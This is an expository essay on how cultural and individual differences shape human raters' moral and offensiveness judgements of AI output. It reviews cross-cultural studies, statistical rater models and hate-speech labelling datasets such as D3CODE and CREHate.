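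The difference also seems to depend on what people have in mind when they judge. In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students first answered questions about either the thoughts or the actions that God wants from people. Yasawans asked about thoughts said that failed attempts deserved almost a point more punishment than those asked about actions did, and they now wanted to punish failed attempts more than accidents. The questions made no clear difference to the Canadians. If a few questions can reverse a group's ranking, the wording of a rating form might also affect how much raters care about intent.

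In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, an essay for Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that numbers like Barrett's can be compared across societies without much more detail about how people in each place understood the stories. Barrett later warned against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intent. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that every society considers intent for some acts and disregards it for others. For instance, people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well, and so judge an accidental poisoning harshly.

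In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe a belief in Madagascar that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people clearly distinguish breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, from breaking it on purpose, which can lead to a village assembly and punitive damages. Barrett and Saxe cite research in which American adults without legal training also ignored intent when they judged speed limit violations.

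The ten-society study supports this view in part. The societies varied about twice as much in how harshly they judged particular acts as in how much intent mattered to them overall. Because of this group-by-item interaction, how a group judges theft is a poor guide to how it judges poisoning. But the comparison doesn't show that intent matters more for some acts than others in each society. Barrett and colleagues tested for that pattern directly and found only a modest effect.

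Participants in all these studies rated how bad an act was, so the studies are better evidence of differences in evaluation than of differences in category boundaries. But intent is part of the meaning of some words. Most English speakers would not say that a chatbot lied if it gave a tourist the wrong opening hours because its information was outdated. McNamara and colleagues cite ethnographic work in Mayan communities in Mexico where people put mistakes and deliberate deception in the same category. A rater who classified false statements this way might well mark the chatbot's answer as "deceptive" while thinking it no worse than other raters do.

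### Who did it to whom

Suppose someone does 80% of a job, but the person they worked with splits the pay equally. This might seem unfair if that person is a salesperson but quite normal if they are a parent. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used this example and seven others in a study of 454 Chinese adults. Participants considered the same acts least immoral when a parent committed them and most immoral when a salesperson did.

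In a later study, 301 Chinese and 273 American adults judged 24 other violations, such as causing emotional harm without apologising, taking more than an equal share of food, or interrupting an important meeting. They imagined their parents, superiors, colleagues and a salesperson committing each violation. Chinese participants were harsher than Americans on superiors, colleagues and salespeople but more lenient on parents, so the results cannot be explained by one group being stricter overall.

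The finding needs confirmation. The Americans were 44 years old on average and the Chinese participants 28, and people's views of their parents may change with age. Ding and colleagues also report the same confidence interval for two studies that used different rating scales, which is probably a mistake. Participants again rated how bad the acts were but did not say which ones they would call bullying or disrespect.

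Other research suggests that relationships carry different moral weight in different places. In studies that Haidt and colleagues describe, North Americans saw helping friends and strangers as a personal choice, while almost all Indian participants saw it as a moral obligation. In *Culture and morality*, Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2025) cite findings that Chinese participants were less likely than Westerners to stand up for a victim of unfair treatment if they had no personal tie to the victim.

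The relationship between two people could easily affect whether raters label a remark as bullying. Some raters may accept a mother telling her son that he has put on weight and should be ashamed of himself, but call the same remark bullying when it comes from a colleague. When the text doesn't say who is speaking, raters have to guess, so two raters who would agree about both cases could still label the remark differently.

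### Grouping by relation or by kind

One theory is that East Asians pay more attention to relationships, even among things that have nothing to do with morality. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) gave Chinese and American students sets of three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "banana", and asked which two were most closely related. Americans more often paired the monkey with the panda, since both are animals, while Chinese students more often paired it with the banana, which monkeys eat.

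The preference for grouping words by relationship depended partly on language. Students from mainland China and Taiwan grouped words this way less often when tested in English. The preference probably also depends on how the question is worded, since "closely related" can mean several things. When Malt and colleagues asked about similarity instead, Chinese and English speakers sorted containers in much the same way.

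Whether students pair a monkey with a panda or a banana is weak evidence about how people judge a cruel remark from a mother or a manager. Neither pairing is wrong, and the task involves no harm or duties to others. It gives little reason to conclude that a Chinese rater will classify the remark by the relationship between the speakers, while an American will classify it by the kind of remark it is. Ding's comparison is more relevant to social situations, even with its flaws.

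### Differences within one country

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found that the boundaries of a word's meaning vary a great deal even within a single country. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each of them one animal or one politician, such as a finch or Abraham Lincoln. Participants then saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which member of each pair was more similar to their own. One of the pairs for the finch was a whale and a penguin.

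Everyone answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most people were not guessing. The researchers used a statistical model to group participants with similar answers into clusters. The model allows for inconsistent replies and adds a cluster only if it explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity. To estimate how many clusters they had missed, the researchers used a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area from a limited sample. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar results.

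These variants are not category boundaries, however. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which birds are finches. The study shows that people who share a country and a language can associate quite different things with the same word, but not that Americans have ten to thirty boundaries for "lie". Marti and colleagues found more variation for politicians than for animals. They did not test words like "offensive", but those may well vary more too.

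Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They usually guessed about two thirds whatever the true figure was, though they guessed higher on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. If raters are equally unaware of disagreement, they will have little reason to mention that they are using "bullying" in an unusual sense, and the person who wrote the form will have little reason to ask.

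Differences within a society can also be larger than differences between societies. In Philadelphia, lower-class adults said 63% of Haidt's offensive acts would be wrong in any country, while students said this of 14%, a gap of 49 percentage points. Students in Philadelphia and Recife differed by 12 points. A company that recruited only students in the two cities would find modest cultural variation and miss most of the disagreement within each city.

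People within a culture draw the boundaries of "immoral" and "lie" in different places, and cultures differ in how common each boundary is. These differences can be large, but "the Chinese boundary" is at best shorthand for where most people in a particular sample drew the line.

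## How a judgement becomes a label

A tick or a blank can have several causes, so a simple model of how people get from an item to a label helps to tell which differences between raters will show up in the data, which will disappear, and which will be mistaken for something else.

### From features to a label

Suppose a rater has to decide whether an act is immoral. She notices some of its features, such as how much harm it does and how uncivilised it is, and combines them into a felt severity, an overall sense of how serious the act is. If the felt severity is above her cut-off, she ticks the box. As a formula:

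felt severity = (harm weight × harm) + (incivility weight × incivility) + strictness + noise

The weights measure how much each feature matters to people in the rater's group. Strictness is a constant that a rater adds to every item's score, positive for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one. Noise is whatever varies from one judgement to the next, such as tiredness or a misread sentence.

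Raters' scores can contain considerable noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares raters' harmfulness scores for pairs of related prompts on a 100-point scale. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Some raters scored two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were reacting to particular words.

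A five-point scale works like the tick box but needs four cut-offs, one between each answer and the next. Statisticians call this an ordered-response model. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that a rater's felt severity exceeds a cut-off c is Φ((m − c)/σ), where m is the severity before noise and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. When m equals c, the chance is 50%, so raters should change their minds most often about borderline items, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did.

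### An invented example

The following invented numbers imitate the pattern that Buchtel and colleagues found. Group A gives harm a weight of 0.9 and incivility a weight of 0.1. Group B gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Both groups have a cut-off of 5, and nobody is especially strict or lenient.

| Act | Harm | Incivility | Severity for group A | Severity for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
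| Spitting on the street | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

Without noise, group A labels killing immoral but not spitting, and group B does the reverse. Each group labels one of the two acts immoral, so an analyst who compares their average strictness will find no difference. The disagreement appears only when the analyst compares the groups on each act separately.

As with the real data, no single correction for strictness would make the groups agree, because group B is more lenient than group A about killing but harsher about spitting.

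Noise weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, about 96% of group A and 34% of group B would call killing immoral, while about 11% of group A and 69% of group B would call spitting immoral. The groups differ by about 60 points on each act, in opposite directions, but their averages over both acts are 53% and 52%.

### What a preference pair removes

For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether to eat rice left on the counter overnight. One reply politely says it's fine (harm 6, incivility 1). The other correctly warns against it but calls the user an idiot (harm 1, incivility 7). Raters choose whichever reply feels less severe.

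Different weights can reverse a preference. For group A, the polite reply has a severity of 5.5 and the rude one 1.6, so its raters choose the rude reply. For group B, the severities are 2.0 and 5.8, so its raters choose the polite one.

A rater's overall strictness can't change which reply they choose. A group B rater who adds 2 points to every score rates the two replies 4.0 and 7.8, and still chooses the polite one. The standard reward model predicts choices from the difference between two scores, so a constant added to both cancels out.

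A cut-off also has no effect when raters only compare degrees of severity, but it does when crossing it carries a fixed penalty. Suppose Claire and Lin both give the modest reply in the kitchen case 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and give the plain reply, "it was me, no trouble", 6. Their guidelines tell them to take off 3 points if a reply recommends lying. Both rate the modest reply's dishonesty at 6, but Claire's cut-off for "lying" is 5 and Lin's is 7. Claire therefore lowers the modest reply to 5 and prefers the plain one, while Lin leaves the modest reply at 8 and prefers it.

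Neither of them would penalise the modest reply if its dishonesty were 4, and both would if it were 8. Their different cut-offs can change the choice only when exactly one of the two replies falls between those cut-offs. Strictness matters in these cases too, because adding a point to every severity has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by a point.

Survey researchers use forced choices partly because they remove differences in how people use rating scales. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in several countries to choose between proposals for AI policy and to rate each one on a seven-point scale. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did. The paper attributes this to response style and relies mainly on the choices. However, the choices would look the same if Chinese respondents really did favour every proposal more. A chatbot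 company's preference pairs have a similar problem, because they don't record whether the rater found both replies unacceptable.

Comparisons can also be more reliable than ratings. In best-worst scaling, raters typically see four items at a time and pick the two extremes. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) used this method to rank words by how positive they are, and found that two groups of raters produced more similar rankings with it than with a rating scale.

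### Perception or cut-off?

Suppose one group feels every act is 2 points less severe than group A does, but has the same cut-off of 5. A second group feels the same severities as group A but has a cut-off of 7. The two groups will label every item identically, however many they see, so an analyst would record the same strictness for both. But the first group takes a milder view of the acts, while the second thinks they are as serious as group A does and reserves the word "immoral" for worse ones.

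*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with age. If a survey asks people only whether they are elderly, middle-aged, a young adult or a child, respondents in a country with a low life expectancy might use "elderly" for anyone over 40. A researcher who saw only the answers could easily misjudge which country had the older population.

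A group-by-item interaction is ambiguous in a similar way. Group B might leave killing unlabelled because it gives harm little weight, or because it considers killing a matter for the law and so applies a different cut-off to it. Group B might also see different features in the same acts. Buchtel's Chinese and American participants hardly agreed about which acts were uncivilised, although the invented example gives both groups the same incivility scores.

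### Response styles

A rater's response style affects the spacing of their cut-offs. With cut-offs at 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, a group B rater would give killing 3 out of 5 and spitting 4. Another group B rater who favours the middle of the scale might have cut-offs at 1, 2, 7 and 9. She would give both acts a 3, although she finds spitting worse.

In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) gave 57 seven-point scales to more than 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the extremes more often than any other group.

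In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each gave 36 ratings of AI output on a five-point scale. The Japanese participants used the two ends of the scale for 26% of their ratings on average, compared with 48% in both Argentina and Italy. The standard deviation within each country was about 20 percentage points, so many individuals didn't fit their country's pattern.

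The figures overstate the Italians' and Argentinians' preference for extreme ratings. Their average rating was just under 2, so most of their extreme answers must have been 1s, which they may have chosen because they were low rather than because they were extreme.

To correct for these habits, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided the result by the spread of that person's ratings. This is sensible if the differences are only in rating style. But if the Japanese participants really heard more of the rated qualities in every piece, the correction would remove that difference too.

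Response styles can also make an AI model look closer to some people than to others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares Europeans' survey answers with those of language models. As a check, it includes an artificial respondent that always picks the exact midpoint and so has no opinions. Its answers were still closer to those of some social groups than others, because the groups differ in how extreme their answers are.

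### Who people compare themselves with

People may also set their cut-offs by what is normal around them. A man of 5 feet 9 inches will probably call himself tall if the men he knows average 5 feet 8. A man of 5 feet 11 will probably call himself short if the men he knows average 6 feet. If a questionnaire asked both men whether they were tall, their answers would make the shorter man seem taller. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect.

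Heine's team was trying to explain why questionnaires often failed to show that East Asians are more group-minded, or interdependent, than North Americans. In 76 earlier comparisons on individualism and collectivism, the results went in the expected direction 42 times and the opposite direction 34 times, which is no better than chance. Yet when the team asked 14 academic specialists on Japan about statements from one such questionnaire, most of them thought every interdependent statement was more typical of Japanese people.

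Heine and colleagues then tested 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Participants rated how well statements about matters such as group harmony described them, once without any comparison, once "compared to most Japanese" and once "compared to most North Americans". The table gives their average interdependence scores.

| Comparison | Canadians | Japanese |
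|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| With people from the other country | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| With people from their own country | 3.35 | 2.62 |

When participants weren't asked to compare themselves with anyone, the Canadians scored slightly higher, though not significantly. When they compared themselves with people from the other country, the Japanese scored 0.74 points higher. When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the Canadians scored 0.73 points higher, perhaps because students who go abroad are less interdependent than most people at home.

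To rule out the possibility that participants were repeating stereotypes about the two countries, Heine's team looked at about 1,700 other people's answers to questionnaires that didn't mention any comparison. Canadians of Asian descent scored higher on interdependence than Canadians of European descent (3.34 to 3.19), but Canadians as a whole scored higher than people in Japan (3.29 to 3.15). The differences are small, but they fit the theory, since Canadians of both backgrounds presumably compare themselves with other Canadians.

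In *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, Kusano and Jami (2025) doubt that the effect distorts comparisons much. If people judge their social standing only against their neighbours, average self-ratings should be unrelated to national wealth. But Kusano and Jami found a strong positive correlation in two large international surveys. They conclude that a label like "upper class" means the same everywhere.

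The result counts against a strong version of the theory, in which people use only local standards. Heine and colleagues did not hold that version and expected the effect to be weaker for some questions than others. A positive correlation is also compatible with a partial effect, in which people in rich countries rate themselves higher than people in poor countries, but by less than the difference in wealth would justify.

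Changing the answer format, for example to a tick box, may not avoid the reference-group effect. *How Are Personality Judgments Made?* reports experiments that support the effect and gave the same results whether people used a seven-point scale, divided up 990 points or chose between two options.

People who rate chatbots judge texts rather than themselves, so this research is only indirect evidence about their ratings, but the same thing could plausibly happen. Someone who spends her evenings in a gaming chat full of swearing may call a comment "slightly offensive" when someone with politer friends would call it "very offensive".

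### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed a way to measure people's cut-offs directly. A survey asks respondents to rate themselves and then, on the same scale, several fictional people described in short stories called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same stories, any difference in how two respondents rate a fictional person should come from how they use the scale.

Their main example is about how much say people feel they have in government, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Everyone in the vignettes lacks clean drinking water. At one end is Alison, whose neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to address the problem. At the other is Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

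In its simplest form, with two vignettes, the correction is:

corrected answer = (own answer − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

For instance, a respondent who rates herself 4 and the two vignettes 2 and 5 gets a corrected answer of 0.67. Another who rates himself 3 and the vignettes 1 and 3 gets a corrected answer of 1. He rated himself lower than she rated herself, but relative to how each of them uses the scale, he has more say than she does.

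In 2002, King's team tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, but the Mexican respondents said they had less say in government than the Chinese respondents did. The vignettes reversed this result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses.

The correction needs two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents perceive the situation in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. The second assumption seems reasonable when the vignette describes a man who cannot vote and has no clean water, but it is much less safe for moral categories.

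Suppose a company assumes that everyone finds killing equally severe and uses it as the anchor for groups A and B. Group B gives it milder labels, so the company infers that group B's cut-offs are higher and raises all of that group's scores by 4.2 points. If it uses spitting as the anchor instead, it infers the opposite and lowers all of group B's scores by 3.5 points. Both corrections are wrong, because the groups have the same cut-offs. If the company used both anchors, it would at least notice that the corrections go in opposite directions, unless it followed King's simple method, which treats vignettes as tied when a respondent ranks them in an unexpected order.

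Vignettes are also useful even when they aren't used to correct survey answers. *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National Incomparability of Survey Measures* uses them to measure how differently people in nine European countries use a left-right scale, and to identify the countries hardest to compare with the rest.

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies anchoring vignettes to ratings of AI output. A related method is to ask raters for their reasons. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) converts each label on a four-point scale, together with the rater's written explanation, into a score from 0 to 100. If two raters chose different labels but gave similar explanations, their scores can move closer together, while the scores of raters who really disagree should stay apart.

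### Testing whether questions work the same way

When a questionnaire has several questions about one attitude, researchers can check it for measurement invariance. If it has this property, people with the same underlying attitude should give the same answers, apart from noise, whichever group they belong to.

The usual test fits a statistical model to each group, then requires more and more of the model to be the same across groups. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) did this with people who rated hate speech, grouped by personality. The first level requires the same questions to reflect the same attitude in every group. The second requires each question to track the attitude equally strongly, and the third requires people with the same attitude to give the same average answer. The fourth and strictest level also requires equal noise. If the model fits much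 worse after a step, the groups differ in that respect. Researchers usually want the third level to hold before they compare group averages.

The test requires some questions that work the same way in every group, but it can't by itself show which ones do. A common solution is to compare each question with the average of all the others. King and colleagues object that this is inconsistent, because it treats every question as trustworthy except when it is the one being tested. An analyst who trusts the answers about killing will find the spitting question biased, while one who trusts the answers about spitting will find the killing question biased.

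The test can also miss a uniform shift. If one group's cut-offs are higher by the same amount on every question, the questions will seem to work equally well in both groups, and the analyst will report a difference in attitudes.

Questions that depend on language are especially likely to fail across countries. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) examined international school tests and found that country-specific effects on individual questions varied least in mathematics, more in science and most in reading. It suggests that reading questions are more sensitive to translation and cultural context. Judging whether a reply is offensive is probably more like the reading test than the mathematics test.

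A full test of whether questions mean the same thing everywhere may not be practical with many countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 1,378 survey questions in 155 countries, so it uses a rougher check within five world regions. A question fails in a region if people's answers to it barely correlate with their estimated position on the wider issue, or correlate in the opposite direction from the full sample. On economic left and right, dropping the failures removed almost a quarter of the answers. The paper says that such a check shows where the assumption of equal meaning is doubtful but can't justify it.

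*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. They are certainly a poor guide to which labels a company should discard. Data from groups A and B would fail the test because the groups draw the boundary of "immoral" in different places, and a company that deleted the items responsible would delete its evidence of that difference.

### Item response theory and AI ratings

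Item response theory is a family of models, originally for exams, that estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. The version that researchers most often use for raters is the many-facet Rasch model. For hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in essentially this form:

log odds of answer k over answer k − 1 = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater − threshold for answer k

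A rater's reluctance to apply a label is the opposite of strictness. Sachdeva and Boudol call this reluctance "severity", so in their usage a more severe rater is less likely to call something hateful.

Disagreement is less alarming under this model, which requires only that each rater be consistent. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers about the same comment.

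*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a model of this kind to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected on summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including AI models and human writers, on seven-point scales. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After correction for each rater's harshness and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of T5 and of the human-written summaries. The new ranking is somewhat uncertain because the researchers fitted the model separately for each source, so the resulting scales may not be exactly comparable.

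The basic Rasch model gives each comment a single hatefulness for all raters, so it allows raters to differ in strictness but not in weights. Used alone on the invented example, it would rate killing and spitting as equally immoral, since each has a tick from one group. It would also rate groups A and B as equally strict and count their complete disagreement as error. The model assumes that a rater is equally strict about everything, which may be unrealistic even within one group, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes. Strictness may also drift over a long session.

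An analyst can model a group-by-item interaction by adding a term for each combination of rater and question. Sachdeva and Boudol did this to compare nine AI models with human raters. They used social media comments that people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from the human ratings.

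All nine AI models judged comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's answers differed significantly from what its overall strictness predicted. The models applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than predicted, but were mostly less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol interpret the largest disagreements as showing that the models took the most serious questions more literally than people did and used "hate speech" more broadly.

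Strictness also varied with the target of a comment. All nine AI models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall strictness predicted, and generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it predicted. The order of the questions affected the ratings of four models. When the researchers put the question on genocide first, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a more severe answer over the next one down fell by almost half.

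A more flexible model lets groups of raters disagree about which items are worse. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts raters of racist texts into clusters. Each cluster has its own ranking of the texts from least to most racist, and the raters within it have their own cut-offs. This model could represent groups A and B correctly. It finds the clusters from the labels alone, so they may not match nationality or any other category a company uses to recruit raters.

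All these models can separate strictness from the qualities of the items only if raters label overlapping sets of items, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress. If raters in Beijing label only Chinese conversations and raters in Vancouver label only English ones, a higher share of "unsafe" labels in Beijing could mean that the raters there are stricter or that the Chinese conversations are less safe, and collecting more labels in the same way would not show which.

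## How far raters' labels differ between countries

Most safety datasets don't record where their raters come from, so they can't show how labels differ between countries. Saakyan and colleagues went through more than a thousand candidate papers and found only eight datasets that report raters' countries as well as details such as age and gender. The largest is D3CODE, in which people from 21 countries rated how offensive they found English social media comments.

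### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from eight regions: the Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, North America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe, and what they call the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). All said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 35 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and every comment had at least three raters from each region.

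The 4,554 comments are not typical of what people post online. Half are comments that earlier raters probably disagreed about, and another 40% mention a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Raters from different regions would probably disagree less about a random sample.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues compared the regions' average ratings on a scale where 0 meant "not offensive at all". The Arab countries had the highest average, at 1.19, followed by Latin America at 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere had the lowest, both at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and social status.

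The gaps between regional averages are small compared with the variation inside each region. The highest and lowest averages are 0.39 points apart, while ratings within those regions have standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points. With about 19,000 ratings per region, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

Half of the participants first read a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity and very rude or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. Labels differed between regions in both halves, but less among those who read the definition. The F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it.

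That drop of about a fifth suggests that a definition helps a little, although an F value also falls when people in the same region answer less consistently. The definition was also of limited use because it described only the top of the scale, while the average ratings were close to the bottom, where people had to decide whether a comment was slightly offensive or not offensive at all.

Ratings varied far more between individuals than between countries. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. A rater's country is therefore little help in predicting how harsh that rater will be.

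These percentages don't show how much countries disagree about particular comments. A similar calculation would attribute almost none of the variance to the difference between the invented groups A and B, even though they disagreed about both killing and spitting.

### Values, and an unusual sample from China

After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire that scored six moral values. Regional differences in two of these values, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), statistically accounted for part of the regional gap in offensiveness ratings. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the figure was 0.05.

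Davani and colleagues conclude that people's own values matter more than their country's norms, because the country averages for Care and Purity had no significant effect. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 21 countries are too few to measure such effects precisely. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was 0.27, larger than the effect of a person's own Care score. Some of the link between values and ratings could also come from response style, since a person who likes high numbers will tend to choose them on both questionnaires.

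The 176 participants in China differed from every other group, with an average rating below 0.6. The averages in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. In the Sinosphere, people with higher Care and Purity scores rated comments as less offensive, the opposite of the pattern elsewhere. Davani and colleagues trace this to the Chinese data and suggest that the cause may be Chinese norms about language or a peculiar sample, two thirds of which was aged between 30 and 50.

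The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out. People in countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to find comments less offensive, but this relationship was significant only without the Chinese participants. D3CODE is therefore poor evidence about Chinese raters in general, particularly since they were judging English comments.

Some participants may also have guessed. They could answer that they didn't understand a comment, and people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Australians probably didn't find English comments harder to understand than people in Vietnam did, so they may just have been more willing to admit when they didn't understand.

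### Why a cultural zone's average measures strictness

Saakyan and colleagues looked for cultural differences in all eight datasets. They assigned raters to cultural zones, which are sets of countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs and values. They then tested whether adding a rater's zone to a statistical model improved its predictions. In simplified form, the model is:

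rating = overall average + item + individual rater + demographics + zone + noise

Adding zones to a model that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. On average, it reduced the unexplained differences between raters by less than 5%.

The zone term is the same for every item. If it is 0.3 for one zone, the model adds 0.3 to that zone's ratings of both a mild joke and a death threat. The term therefore measures overall strictness. A boundary difference would show up as a group-by-item interaction, which the model doesn't include. Saakyan and colleagues did test whether zone changes the effect of age, gender or ethnicity, and found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE, but these interactions are between characteristics of the rater and don't involve the item.

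In two of the six datasets, even the difference in strictness is uncertain, because people from different zones judged different things. In CulturalFrames, raters judged whether AI-generated images were stereotypical, and each culture had its own set of images. In PRISM, raters judged their own conversations with a chatbot. Zone explained more of the differences between raters in CulturalFrames (18.5%) than in any other dataset, but some of that may be due to differences between the sets of images.

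Labels for individual comments reveal more about boundaries. Davani and colleagues list three D3CODE comments that split the eight regions evenly. One accused supporters of Donald Trump of defending a Christian "child predator". The majority label was "offensive" in Oceania and "not offensive" in the Arab countries. Oceania was one of the two most lenient regions overall and the Arab countries were the harshest, so strictness alone would have produced the opposite result.

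But a few raters can easily produce such a split by chance. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, eight groups of three raters would split four to four 27% of the time. Davani and colleagues also chose these comments for showing the most disagreement.

Agreement was low even among raters from the same region. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters in sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 with one another and 0.10 with raters elsewhere. That was the largest relative difference of any region. In the Sinosphere, raters agreed no more with one another than with outsiders.

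### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared disagreement between countries with the amount expected by chance. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 social media posts. Five people from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled every post as hate or not, after reading a definition and some examples. Each country's label for a post was the one most of its five raters chose.

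The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 78.8% of posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often, at 83.7%, and labels from Singapore and South Africa least often, at 74.0%.

To find out how much of this disagreement was due to nationality, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels for each post, regardless of the raters' countries. These mixed groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, while groups of the same size from two different countries disagreed on about 21% on average. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred between any two small groups of people.

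Some pairs of countries differed more than the average. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, far more than the random draws can explain, while Australia and Britain agreed more often than random groups did. Culture may not be the only reason Singapore stands out, because its raters came from a different recruitment platform than all the others and agreed with one another less than raters in any other country did.

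Much of the difference between countries was in how strict their raters were. In eight of the ten pairs of countries, raters in one country used the "hate" label significantly more often than raters in the other. But which country was stricter depended on the post. Most Australian raters labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hate and most South African raters did not, while the reverse was true for a comment that used a slur for Travellers.

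A consistent difference in strictness doesn't explain both results, although with five raters per country, either could be due to chance. Differences in knowledge could also explain them. A rater who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood may not see what the joke is about, even if they draw the boundary of "hate" where everyone else does.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries. They thought sarcasm was the most common cause of disagreement, followed by raters' personal views on divisive subjects. These are the researchers' interpretations, since they did not ask the raters for their reasons.

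### Where the order of severity reverses

The best evidence that countries rank harms differently comes from a survey with many more people per item. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of harmful content. One example was a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. For each kind they saw, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. About 100 people in each country judged each kind.

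People in different countries use different currencies, and some people set higher fines than others, so Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to have the same lowest and highest amounts. This removes most differences in strictness, because a person who fines everything heavily ends up with the same range as one who fines everything lightly. The remaining differences are mainly in which harms people consider worse than others.

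The researchers ranked the 66 kinds of content in each country, with 1 as the most severe, and grouped them by topic. "Violence" included images of mutilated people, and "regulated goods" included the sale of marijuana. The table shows the median rank of each topic in four countries.

| Country | Violence | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 42 |
| Brazil | 27 | 46.5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 25 |
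| Vietnam | 40 | 23 |

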